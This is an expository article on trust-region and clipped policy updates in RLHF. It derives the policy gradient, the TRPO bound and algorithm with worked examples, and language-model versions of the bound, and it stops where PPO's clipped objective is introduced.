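# Trust-region and clipped policy updates in reinforcement learning from human feedback

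## Background: reinforcement learning on a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgments of its own answers. People compare answers, a second network learns to predict which ones they prefer, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher with the second network. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) used the method to steer the style of short continuations and to summarise articles. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) applied it to GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. OpenAI then trained ChatGPT in much the same way. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*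 (Lambert, 2026), RLHF is now one of several training stages after pretraining.

In this method, the model is trained on answers it generates itself. If one update changes the model a great deal, answers collected before the update no longer reflect how the model behaves, and estimates based on them become inaccurate. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) are designed to keep each update small enough to avoid this.

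### Text as a series of decisions

In reinforcement learning, an agent in some state takes an action, moves to a new state and collects a reward. Lambert's *Lecture 3* applies this scheme to a language model. The state is the prompt plus the tokens (words or pieces of words) written so far, and the action is the next token. The new state is the old text with that token appended, so the only randomness is in the choice of token. The policy, the rule that gives each possible action a probability, is the language model.

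An episode runs from the prompt to the end of the answer, and one sampled answer is called a rollout. The reward is zero at every token except the last, which receives a single score for the whole answer. For a 500-token answer, the algorithm has to work out from that one score which of the 500 token choices made it high or low.

Some researchers prefer a coarser description, in which the whole answer is one action and the episode ends after a single step. *CPGD* (2025) presents this description alongside the token-level one. An answer's reward is the same in both, but the token-level description compares two versions of the model by their probabilities for each token, while the coarser one uses their probabilities for the entire answer.

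### The training loop

The loop needs a starting model and a source of rewards. Ouyang and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations written by labelers. They then showed labelers between four and nine answers to the same prompt and asked for a ranking. From the rankings they trained a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number. For each pair of answers the training loss was

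$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer, $y_l$ the other one, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of 1 between two scores thus corresponds to a 73% chance that a labeler prefers the higher-scoring answer.

Each round of reinforcement learning then goes as follows:

1. The current model writes answers to a batch of prompts. This version of the model is the old policy for the rest of the round.
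2. The reward model scores each answer, and the algorithm subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting model.
3. The algorithm estimates an advantage for each token: how much better things went than one would have expected at that point. In PPO the expectation comes from a value model, a second network that predicts the final reward from a partial answer. Other methods compare several answers to the same prompt.
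4. The optimiser takes one or more gradient steps that make tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely. The updated model writes the next batch.

Ziegler and colleagues collected 512 or 1,024 answers per batch, depending on the task, and passed over each batch four times before sampling again.

Training on verifiable rewards uses the same algorithms and changes only the second step. A program checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether code passes its tests, and the result replaces the reward model's score. This reward is usually 0 or 1, so it is coarser than a learned score, but if the checker is accurate, the policy has fewer scoring errors to exploit.

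### The policy gradient

The aim is to choose parameters $\theta$ that maximise the expected reward. For a single prompt $x$,

$$J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ and $R$ its reward. Nobody can sum over all possible answers, so the gradient has to take a form that samples can estimate. The derivative of a logarithm supplies it: since $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla\pi/\pi$, one can write $\nabla\pi$ as $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, and

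$$\nabla J=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

This is an average over the model's own answers. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and the gradient splits into one term per token:

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big],$$

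with $s_t$ the text so far and $a_t$ the token chosen.

The formula is correct on average but noisy. If all rewards lie between 0.4 and 0.9, it pushes up the probability of every token that happens to turn up in the sample, and good tokens win only because they get a harder push. Subtracting a baseline $b(s_t)$, a number that depends on the state but not on the token chosen, removes much of the noise. It leaves the expected gradient alone, because token probabilities always sum to 1:

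$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,b(s)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b(s)\,\nabla\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b(s)\,\nabla 1=0.$$

The usual baseline is the expected reward from that state, $V(s)$. Write $Q(s,a)$ for the expected reward after choosing token $a$ there. The advantage is $A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$, and the gradient becomes

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

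Both $Q$ and $V$ depend on which policy finishes the answer, so a token's advantage can change when the policy changes.

### Reusing samples from the old policy

Strictly, the formula holds for only one gradient step, because that step changes the policy and the batch was sampled from the old one. Discarding the batch would be wasteful, since a model generates an answer one token at a time but can compute the probabilities of all the tokens in a finished answer in a single pass.

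Reweighting lets the algorithm keep the batch. For any quantity $f$,

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,f(a)=\sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}\,f(a),$$

so an average over the new policy equals a weighted average over the old one. The weight is the probability ratio $\rho_t$. For the token $a_t$ chosen in state $s_t$, it is $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ divided by $\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)$.

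If the old policy gave a token probability 0.2 and the new one gives it 0.3, the ratio is 1.5, and each sample of that token gets a weight of 1.5.

A full correction would multiply the ratios of all the tokens in an answer. That product behaves badly. With a ratio of 1.01 at each of 1,000 tokens it comes to about 21,000, and with 0.99 it comes to about 0.00004, so a few answers can dominate the whole batch. TRPO and PPO use the separate token ratios and maximise

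$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[\sum_t \rho_t\,A^{\text{old}}(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

a surrogate objective: a quantity computed from the old policy's samples that stands in for the true expected reward. As Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, point out, the token ratio corrects the choice of token at each state, but the states themselves still occur as often as the old policy visited them. At the old parameters the surrogate and the true objective have the same gradient. Further away they part.

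Han and Hu also note that most systems sample with one program and train with another, and that the two can give the same token different probabilities even when their parameters are identical. This training-inference mismatch can move the ratio away from 1 before any update.

### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Two measures of the gap between policies recur in this field. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log ratio of the probabilities, here taken under the old policy:

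$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)=\sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)}{\pi_\theta(a)}.$$

It is zero when the policies agree, and swapping them generally changes its value, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$D_{\text{TV}}=\tfrac12\sum_a\big|\pi_{\text{old}}(a)-\pi_\theta(a)\big|.$$

The total variation distance between the old and new policies is the amount of probability that has moved from some tokens to others. It equals half the average of $|1-\rho|$ over the old policy's samples, an identity listed in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

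Suppose a state has only three possible next tokens, and the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The expected reward at this state under the old policy is 0.55.

| Token | Success rate if the old policy finishes | Advantage | Old policy | Modest update | Large update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.4 | −0.15 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.9 | +0.35 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

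For the large update, total variation is ½(0.45 + 0.25 + 0.70) = 0.70. The KL divergence, with natural logarithms, is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.05) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.05) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9), or about 1.39. For the modest update, total variation is 0.10 and KL divergence is 0.026. Total variation is therefore seven times larger for the large update, while KL divergence is about fifty times larger, because KL grows roughly with the square of a small change and rises steeply when a common token becomes rare.

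Total variation is at most $\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}/2}$ by Pinsker's inequality, which *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) applies to TRPO. For the large update, this bound is 0.83, and the actual total variation is 0.70. Limiting KL divergence therefore also limits total variation, which theorists use to state the guarantee behind TRPO.

### What goes wrong after a large step

C has the highest advantage in the table, but moving most of the probability to C in one step can lower the expected reward. The success rate of 0.9 after C is the rate when the old policy writes the rest of the answer. The same parameters control the probabilities at every position, so a step large enough to raise C from 0.20 to 0.90 will probably also change the probabilities of the tokens that come after C. Suppose the success rate after C falls from 0.9 to 0.3, while the rates after A and B stay the same. The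 expected reward is then 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.90 × 0.3 = 0.315, down from 0.55 at the start of training.

The surrogate still predicts an improvement. The new probabilities and old advantages give a gain of 0.305 at the first token. The loss after C is 0.6 per visit, but the surrogate weights it by how often the old policy chose C, which was 20% of the time, and so subtracts only 0.12. This leaves a predicted gain of 0.185. The new policy chooses C 90% of the time, so the actual deduction is 0.54 and the actual change is a loss of 0.235.

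The same error matters little for the modest update. The surrogate predicts a gain of 0.035, and the true gain is 0.030 if the success rate after C falls from 0.9 to 0.85. The example also understates the risk of the large step because it treats the advantages as exact. In practice they are estimated from a finite batch, and the estimate for a rare token may be based on only a few answers.

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own training data, so a bad step also affects the next batch. In supervised learning, the dataset stays the same and the next step can repair the damage. Token A is now the best choice, with a success rate of 0.5 against 0.3 for C, but the policy picks it only 5% of the time. If a batch passes through this state ten times, there is a 60% chance that it contains no example of A, compared with about 0.1% under the old policy. *Trust Region Policy Optimization*,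 a page in OpenAI's Spinning Up course, warns that a single bad step can collapse performance, even if it changes the parameters only slightly.

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, tested what happens when nothing limits the policy update. They trained small networks on seven simulated robot tasks, reused each batch for several passes, and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Maximising the plain surrogate gave an average of −0.39, worse than acting at random. The average was negative because of one task, a running robot called half cheetah. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 units, which makes them very different from a pretrained language model, so the result shows that unlimited updates can do harm but not how serious the problem is in RLHF.

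### Two limits that are easy to confuse

Keeping the new policy close to the old one keeps the current batch usable. The old policy is the version that generated that batch, so it changes every round. An algorithm that takes exactly one gradient step per batch before sampling a new one doesn't need the probability ratio between the new and old policies, at least while its sampling and training software compute the same probabilities.

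Keeping the policy close to the reference model serves a different purpose from limiting each update. The reference model is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning began, and the penalty in the second step of the loop measures how far the policy has drifted from it. Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty, including that it keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. A reward model may give high scores to nonsense when the text is very different from its training data. This is less of a concern when the reward comes from a reliable check, and Lambert reports that people often weaken or drop the penalty when training on verifiable rewards. The reason for limiting each update still applies, because samples become stale regardless of how the reward is computed.

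Papers use "reference policy" and "trust region" in different ways. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) writes a trust-region term with a "fixed reference policy" and names the old policy as a typical choice for it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the penalty toward the starting model as a trust region. A trust-region term around the old policy and a penalty toward the starting model can both take the form of a KL divergence, so their formulas look alike. The reference model can also change during training, as in the experiments in *ARMOR* (2026), which reset it to the best model so far when continuing a long run.

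The three-token example shows how much the two limits can differ. Seven updates in the same direction, each with a total variation of 0.10, lead from the old policy in the table to the large update's probabilities. Each update stays close to the policy that generated its batch and uses freshly measured advantages, yet together they move the model 0.70 from where it began. Returning to the starting point in one update would reduce the distance from the reference model to zero, but it would move the policy as far from the one that generated the current batch as the harmful large update did.

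## The case for an exact trust region: TRPO

At the old policy, the surrogate and the true reward have the same gradient, so a small enough step that raises one also raises the other. The gradient alone doesn't determine how small the step has to be. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) proved a bound on the surrogate's error for a given change in the policy. TRPO is their attempt to turn the proof into an algorithm. It measures the KL divergence between the old and new policies over all possible actions and rejects any step that exceeds a fixed limit.

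### The performance difference identity

The argument starts from an exact formula for the gap between two policies' rewards. Schulman, Levine and colleagues took it from Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*:

$$J(\pi)=J(\pi_{\text{old}})+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t A^{\text{old}}(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. Robotics researchers often set it just below 1, while language-model training usually has no discount ($\gamma=1$).

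If we run the new policy, score each action by how much better it was than the old policy's expectation, and add up the scores, the average total is exactly the difference in reward between the two policies. This follows from the definition of an advantage, which is the expected value of the reward received now, plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. When we add the advantages along a whole path, the values cancel in pairs, leaving the total reward minus the value of the starting state. The average value of the starting state is $J(\pi_{\text{old}})$.

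The formula requires states visited by the new policy, which are unavailable before the update, so the surrogate $L$ uses the old policy's states instead. In the three-token example, this substitution accounts for the whole 0.42 gap between the predicted gain of 0.185 and the actual loss of 0.235, because the large update changes how often the policy reaches the state after C.

### Bounding the error

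Kakade and Langford had already bounded this error for one kind of update. Their algorithm, conservative policy iteration, first looks for the policy $\pi'$ that maximises the surrogate. It then moves only part of the way there, by mixing the two policies at every state:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{old}}+\alpha\,\pi'.$$

The surrogate gain of the mixture is proportional to $\alpha$, while the worst possible error grows with $\alpha^2$. A small enough $\alpha$ therefore guarantees an improvement whenever $\pi'$ has a positive surrogate gain. The drawback is that a mixture of two neural networks is generally not a network of the same shape, so after many updates the algorithm would have to keep many networks and choose among them at random.

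Schulman, Levine and colleagues extended the result to any new policy. They replaced $\alpha$ with the largest total variation between the two policies at any state:

$$J(\pi)\;\ge\;J(\pi_{\text{old}})+L(\pi)-\frac{4\varepsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,D^2,\qquad D=\max_s D_{\text{TV}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state.

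Their main proof uses a coupling, a way of drawing from two distributions jointly so that the results agree as often as possible. If the total variation is $D$, the two draws can agree with probability $1-D$. Imagine both policies acting from the same random seed:

1. Until the first disagreement, both policies are in the same state, so the surrogate makes no error about which states occur.
2. The chance of at least one disagreement before step $t$ is at most $1-(1-D)^t$, or roughly $tD$ when $D$ is small.
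3. At any given state, the new policy's average advantage is at most $2D\varepsilon$ in size, because the old policy's average advantage is zero and the two differ only when they disagree.
4. The error at step $t$ is therefore at most $4\varepsilon D\,(1-(1-D)^t)$. Adding up these terms with the discount gives the penalty in the bound.

An error needs two disagreements, one to reach a different state and one to act differently there. That is why the penalty contains $D^2$.

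The constant in front is large. With $\gamma=0.99$, the value used in the TRPO experiments, $4\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 39,600. If no advantage exceeds 1 and the penalty is capped at 0.1, an update can move at most 0.0016 of the policy's probability at any state.

### Why maximising the bound cannot lower the reward

Squared total variation is never larger than KL divergence, so the bound also holds with the largest KL divergence at any state in place of $D^2$. Write $C$ for the constant $4\varepsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ and define

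$$M(\pi)=J(\pi_{\text{old}})+L(\pi)-C\,D_{\text{KL}}^{\max}(\pi_{\text{old}},\pi).$$

$M$ is never above the true reward. At the old policy it equals the true reward, because there the surrogate gain and the divergence are both zero. If $\pi_{\text{new}}$ maximises $M$, then

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}})\;\ge\;M(\pi_{\text{new}})\;\ge\;M(\pi_{\text{old}})\;=\;J(\pi_{\text{old}}).$$

Each round either raises the reward or leaves it unchanged. This doesn't require finding the maximum of $M$, since any policy with a higher $M$ than the old one raises the reward. Statisticians call this scheme minorization-maximization, and the expectation-maximization algorithm is another example of it.

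The chain of inequalities relies on exact advantages and on the divergence at every state the policy could reach, and no real training run has either.

### From the theorem to the algorithm

TRPO departs from the theorem in several places, and Schulman, Levine and colleagues list the main ones themselves.

The first change concerns the penalty. With the theoretical $C$ the steps would be tiny, and the team found it hard to choose a smaller coefficient that worked reliably. TRPO replaces the penalty with a constraint:

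$$\max_\theta\; L(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \overline{D}_{\text{KL}}(\theta_{\text{old}},\theta)\le\delta.$$

TRPO also averages the divergence over the states in the batch, as the bar over $D_{\text{KL}}$ indicates. The theorem needs the maximum divergence, which would require one constraint for every state. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, give a short proof that no average can substitute for the maximum. Suppose the two policies agree everywhere except after one rare piece of text, where their KL divergence is 1. If that text appears once in a thousand samples, the average is 0.001 but the maximum is 1. A limit of 0.01 on the average would allow this update.

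TRPO also has to estimate advantages from samples, which introduces error. Kakade and Langford allowed for this error in their analysis, but the TRPO proof leaves it out for simplicity.

After these changes the guarantee no longer applies. Lee (2026) tells students in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* that a higher surrogate does not guarantee a higher true return. The steps in the TRPO experiments, which used $\delta=0.01$, were also far too large for the theorem to guarantee improvement. With $\gamma=0.99$ and advantages of at most 1, the theorem's penalty on the surrogate gain would be 39,600 × 0.01 = 396, even if no state's KL divergence exceeded the average.

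### One TRPO step

The constrained problem has no closed-form solution for a neural network, so TRPO solves a simplified version and then checks the answer. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the parameters. Near the old policy,

$$L\approx g^\top\Delta,\qquad \overline{D}_{\text{KL}}\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top A\,\Delta.$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the surrogate, and $A$ is the Fisher matrix, which holds the second derivatives of the average KL divergence. The expansion of the divergence has no linear term because the divergence is at its minimum, zero, when the parameters haven't moved. The matrix $A$ is written without arguments to distinguish it from the advantage $A(s,a)$.

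The problem is now to get the most gain for a fixed amount of divergence. At the best step, the gradient of the gain is a multiple of the gradient of the divergence, so $g$ is a multiple of $A\Delta$ and $\Delta$ is a multiple of $A^{-1}g$. The update then proceeds as follows:

1. Collect rollouts with the current policy, estimate the advantages, and compute $g$.
2. Solve $As=g$ approximately for the direction $s\approx A^{-1}g$.
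3. Find the length $\beta$ at which the approximate divergence equals the limit. Setting $\tfrac12\beta^2 s^\top As=\delta$ gives $\beta=\sqrt{2\delta/s^\top As}$.
4. Try the step $\beta s$. Compute the real surrogate and the real average KL divergence on the batch. If the surrogate has not improved or the divergence is over $\delta$, shrink the step by a constant factor and try again.

The fourth part, the backtracking line search, matters because the approximations hold only close to the old parameters. Schulman, Levine and colleagues found that without it, the algorithm occasionally took steps so large that performance collapsed. If no step passes the line search, the algorithm keeps the old policy.

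In the second part, the matrix $A$ has one row and one column per parameter, so for any sizeable network it is too big to store. The conjugate gradient method avoids this because it only needs the product of $A$ with a vector. It builds the solution from a series of directions, each chosen so that moving along it does not undo the progress made along the earlier ones. TRPO runs it for ten iterations.

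Each Fisher-vector product takes three steps. The first computes how a small parameter change alters the network's outputs. The second multiplies the result by the Fisher matrix of the output distribution, which has a simple form for common distributions. The third carries the result back to the parameters by ordinary backpropagation. Together, the steps take about as much computation as one gradient.

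#### A worked example

Take a policy with two parameters, and let

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0.25\end{pmatrix},\qquad g=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \delta=0.01.$$

The surrogate rises at the same rate with either parameter, but a change to the first produces sixteen times as much divergence as an equal change to the second.

Conjugate gradient starts along $g$ and reaches (0.47, 0.47) after one iteration. The second iteration gives the exact answer, $s=(0.25,\,4)$. Since $s^\top As=4.25$, the step length is $\sqrt{0.02/4.25}\approx0.0686$. The update is (0.017, 0.274), with a predicted gain of about 0.29.

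A plain gradient step moves both parameters equally. At the same divergence of 0.01, the step is (0.0686, 0.0686) and its predicted gain is about 0.14.

| | Change in parameter 1 | Change in parameter 2 | Share of divergence from parameter 1 | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.069 | 0.069 | 94% | 0.14 |
| TRPO | 0.017 | 0.274 | 6% | 0.29 |

The plain gradient step uses nearly all of the allowed divergence on the parameter that gives the least gain per unit of divergence. TRPO uses most of it on the parameter that gives the most, so its predicted gain is about twice as large. Even if the line search halved the TRPO step, which would cut the divergence to about a quarter, the predicted gain would be 0.146, still slightly more than that of the full gradient step.

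The size of this advantage depends entirely on $A$. If both diagonal entries were equal, the two steps would be identical. Stopping conjugate gradient after one iteration would also give the plain gradient direction, so all of the correction for curvature comes from the later iterations.

### The natural gradient

The direction $A^{-1}g$ is older than TRPO. Kakade (2001), in *A Natural Policy Gradient*, brought it into reinforcement learning from work by the statistician Shun-ichi Amari. The objection to the ordinary gradient was that it depends on the units of the parameters. In the worked example, measuring the first parameter in units half as large and the second in units twice as large would leave the policy unchanged, but the plain gradient step would become the TRPO step. The Fisher matrix measures distance between the distributions themselves, so that distance does not depend on the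 parameters' units.

Kakade also gave a reason to expect faster learning. For a common class of policies, an infinitely long step along the natural gradient leads to a policy that picks only the best action, according to a linear estimate of the action values. The same step along the ordinary gradient leads to an action that is better than average but not necessarily the best.

A toy problem with two states shows how the ordinary gradient can go wrong. Staying in the first state gives a reward of 1 and staying in the second gives 2, but the policy initially spends 80% of its time in the first. The ordinary gradient weights learning in each state by how often the policy visits it, so the policy learned to stay in the first state. Its time in the second fell to about one part in ten million before it recovered. The natural gradient reached the best policy about ten million times sooner. It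 also did far better on Tetris, although the ordinary gradient eventually caught up on a smaller board.

Kakade's update multiplies $A^{-1}g$ by a fixed step size, whereas TRPO fixes the divergence at $\delta$. If the gradient doubles during training, Kakade's step doubles in length and the divergence roughly quadruples. TRPO keeps the same direction but scales the step down to keep the divergence at $\delta$. Kakade had noted that adding a line search would guarantee improvement, and TRPO includes one.

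### The 2015 experiments

Schulman, Levine and colleagues tested TRPO on simulated robots and Atari games. The policy networks were small, with 364 parameters for the swimmer, 4,806 for the one-legged hopper, 8,206 for the two-legged walker and 33,500 for each Atari game. All the experiments used $\delta=0.01$. Each robot's policy trained for 200 updates, with 50,000 simulation steps per update for the swimmer and a million for the hopper and the walker.

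The comparison with the natural gradient is the most informative. The team ran that method with a fixed penalty, tried step sizes a factor of three apart, and kept the best. It did well on the two easier tasks, the swimmer and pole balancing. On the hopper and the walker it never produced a forward gait, while TRPO learned to hop and to walk. Both methods used the same kind of update direction, so the difference came from how they chose the step length. This is good evidence for fixing the divergence of each update, at least on tasks of this size and over five runs per method.

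Two other comparisons tested the approximations. The team constrained the maximum KL divergence, as the theorem requires, on pole balancing, the only task small enough to allow it. The policy learned somewhat more slowly than it did with a constraint on the average KL divergence. The team also estimated the Fisher matrix from the sampled actions alone, instead of averaging over all possible actions as TRPO does, and found a similar rate of improvement.

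The Atari results were mixed. TRPO came in two versions. The single-path version samples complete games. The vine version returns to selected states and tries several actions from each, which gives better advantage estimates but needs a simulator that can restart anywhere. (A language model meets that condition easily, since any partial answer can serve as a new prompt.)

| Game | Deep Q-learning | UCC-I | TRPO, single path | TRPO, vine |
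|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 4,092 | 5,702 | 1,425 | 860 |
| Breakout | 168 | 380 | 10.8 | 34.2 |
| Enduro | 470 | 741 | 535 | 431 |
| Pong | 20 | 21 | 20.9 | 20.9 |
| Q\*bert | 1,952 | 20,025 | 1,974 | 7,733 |
| Seaquest | 1,705 | 2,995 | 1,909 | 788 |
| Space Invaders | 581 | 692 | 568 | 450 |

The better of the two TRPO versions beat deep Q-learning, which learns the value of each action directly, on four of seven games. It lost on all seven to UCC-I, which trains a network to imitate a planner that searches ahead in the game. Each score comes from a single run, and the team warned that results varied a lot between runs. They claimed only that the same method, with no tuning for games, gave reasonable scores on very different problems.

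These results do not establish what happens in a language model. The smallest InstructGPT model had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly 39,000 times as many as the largest policy tested.

### The bound for language models

The 2015 theorem cannot be applied to RLHF as it stands. Without a discount, $\gamma=1$ and the penalty is infinite. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derived a version for answers of at most $T$ tokens with one reward at the end. They begin with an exact identity:

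$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{old}})=\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\Big[R\sum_t(\rho_t-1)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\Big[R\sum_t(\rho_t-1)\Big(1-\prod_{j>t}\rho_j\Big)\Big].$$

The first term on the right is the surrogate, written with the reward of the whole answer instead of the advantages used in $L$. With exact advantages, the two forms have the same expected value. The second term is the error. A full correction would multiply each token's ratio by the ratios of all the tokens after it, but the surrogate replaces the product of those later ratios with 1.

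To bound the error, let $\xi$ be the largest absolute reward and $D$ the largest total variation at any token. The size of $\rho_t-1$ averages at most $2D$. The total variation between the two policies' distributions over the rest of the answer is at most $(T-t)D$, so the last factor averages at most $2(T-t)D$. Token $t$ then contributes at most $4\xi(T-t)D^2$, and the sum over all tokens gives

$$J(\pi)\;\ge\;J(\pi_{\text{old}})+L(\pi)-2\xi\,T(T-1)\,D^2.$$

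The answer length $T$ takes the place of $1/(1-\gamma)$. With rewards of at most 1 and answers of 1,000 tokens, the penalty is about two million times $D^2$. Keeping the penalty to 0.1 requires a $D$ of about 0.0002. No token's probability could then change by more than that in any context, so a probability of 0.5 could rise only to about 0.5002. For answers of 10,000 tokens, the limit on $D$ is ten times smaller.

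Li and colleagues derived the same quadratic growth and called the result vacuous. For 4,096 tokens, a KL divergence of 0.0001 at each token and rewards between 0 and 1, they calculated an error bound of 1,677. They then found tighter bounds. The simplest adds up the KL divergences along an answer and then applies Pinsker's inequality. The limit on the total variation of the text so far then grows roughly with the square root of its length, rather than with the length itself, which lowers the error bound to 35.

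Li and colleagues' best bound, 4.1, also assumes that the total variation is at most 0.005 at any single token and at most 0.05 between the distributions over whole answers. This bound is four times the largest possible reward, although they describe their guarantees as non-vacuous. It becomes useful only for smaller updates. If both total variation limits were ten times smaller, the bound would be 0.04.

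#### Averages and positions

Qi and colleagues also give a bound that depends on an average instead of a maximum. Its penalty is $4\xi\bar D$, where $\bar D$ is the total variation summed over the tokens of an answer and averaged over the old policy's answers. The penalty has no $T^2$ factor, and one rare token with a large shift adds little to it. This bound seems to justify TRPO's use of an average.

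However, the average bound limits how much an update can lose but cannot guarantee that any update is an improvement. The surrogate gain is an average of rewards no larger than $\xi$, multiplied by deviations $\rho_t-1$ whose sizes add up to $2\bar D$ on average. The gain can never exceed $2\xi\bar D$, so subtracting the penalty of $4\xi\bar D$ leaves a negative number unless the policy hasn't moved. Only the quadratic bound can guarantee improvement, because its penalty shrinks faster than the gain as the step gets smaller.

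The derivation also shows that earlier tokens matter more. A shift at token $t$ affects the $T-t$ tokens after it, so in a 1,000-token answer the first token has a weight of 999 and the last has a weight of 0. If every token moves by the same amount, the first 29% of the answer accounts for half of the penalty. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* builds on this by adding a second limit, on the average divergence over each prefix of the answer. Setting this limit to half the single-token limit halves the penalty. With the penalty held at 0.1, the single-token limit for a 1,000-token answer can then rise from about 0.0002 to about 0.0003.

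### What the bound can and cannot justify

The bound does justify the general idea of a trust region. Halving a small update roughly halves the surrogate gain but cuts the penalty to a quarter, so if the surrogate has any slope, some step is small enough to guarantee an improvement. The relevant distance in the bound is how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from those of the policy that generated the samples, not the distance between parameters or the distance from the reference model.

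This is a problem for systems with a training-inference mismatch. Li and colleagues describe how such a mismatch can arise in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks. A tiny rounding difference can change which subnetworks handle a token, and its probability can be 0.9 in the sampling software and 0.001 in the training software. The total variation at that token is then about 0.9 before any update, so no step size can satisfy the bound.

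The bound can't be used to choose the limit. Qi and colleagues, who derived the language-model version, set the threshold in their algorithm at a total variation of 0.15 or 0.2 per token. At 1,000 tokens and $\xi=1$, a shift of 0.15 at every token would give a penalty of about 45,000, but their training runs were stable. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers the worst combination of rewards and policy changes. An ordinary update may be far from that case.

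The three-token example illustrates how loose the bound can be. If the rest of the answer counts as one more token, so that $T=2$, and the modest update moves at most 0.10 of the probability at either token, the penalty is 0.04. The surrogate gain is 0.035, so the bound cannot rule out a small loss. The reward actually rises by 0.030. Even in this two-token answer, the surrogate's error is only 0.005, an eighth of the penalty.

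For the same reason, the bound doesn't help in choosing between TRPO and a method that needs less computation, such as PPO. Neither keeps its updates within the range where the guarantee holds, so a comparison has to be based on how well each one trains the policy.

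## The case for clipping: PPO

TRPO solves a linear system and runs a line search for every update. In the 2017 PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues set out to match TRPO's reliability and data efficiency by making several passes over each batch with a standard optimiser such as Adam. Repeated passes with the plain policy gradient often produced destructively large updates. A standard optimiser has no constraint or line search to prevent these, so the objective itself had to limit them.

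"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" describes TRPO as relatively complicated and incompatible with networks that contain noise, such as dropout (which switches off random units during training), or that share parameters between the policy and the value model. A fixed KL penalty would have been simpler, but its coefficient had already proved hard to choose in the work on TRPO, and the best value could change even within one problem.

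The objections to TRPO about noise and shared parameters have mattered little in RLHF. Ziegler and colleagues trained their policy without dropout. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) did the same in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, because dropout makes token probabilities irreproducible and so disturbs PPO's ratios. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's work on summarising Reddit posts, gave the value model separate parameters because updates to a shared network could partly destroy the pretrained policy. For language models, the main objection left from 2017 is therefore that TRPO is complicated.

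### The clipped objective

PPO maximises

$$L^{\text{clip}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[\sum_t\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\;\text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big],$$

where $A_t$ is the estimated advantage and $\epsilon$ the clip range, usually 0.2.

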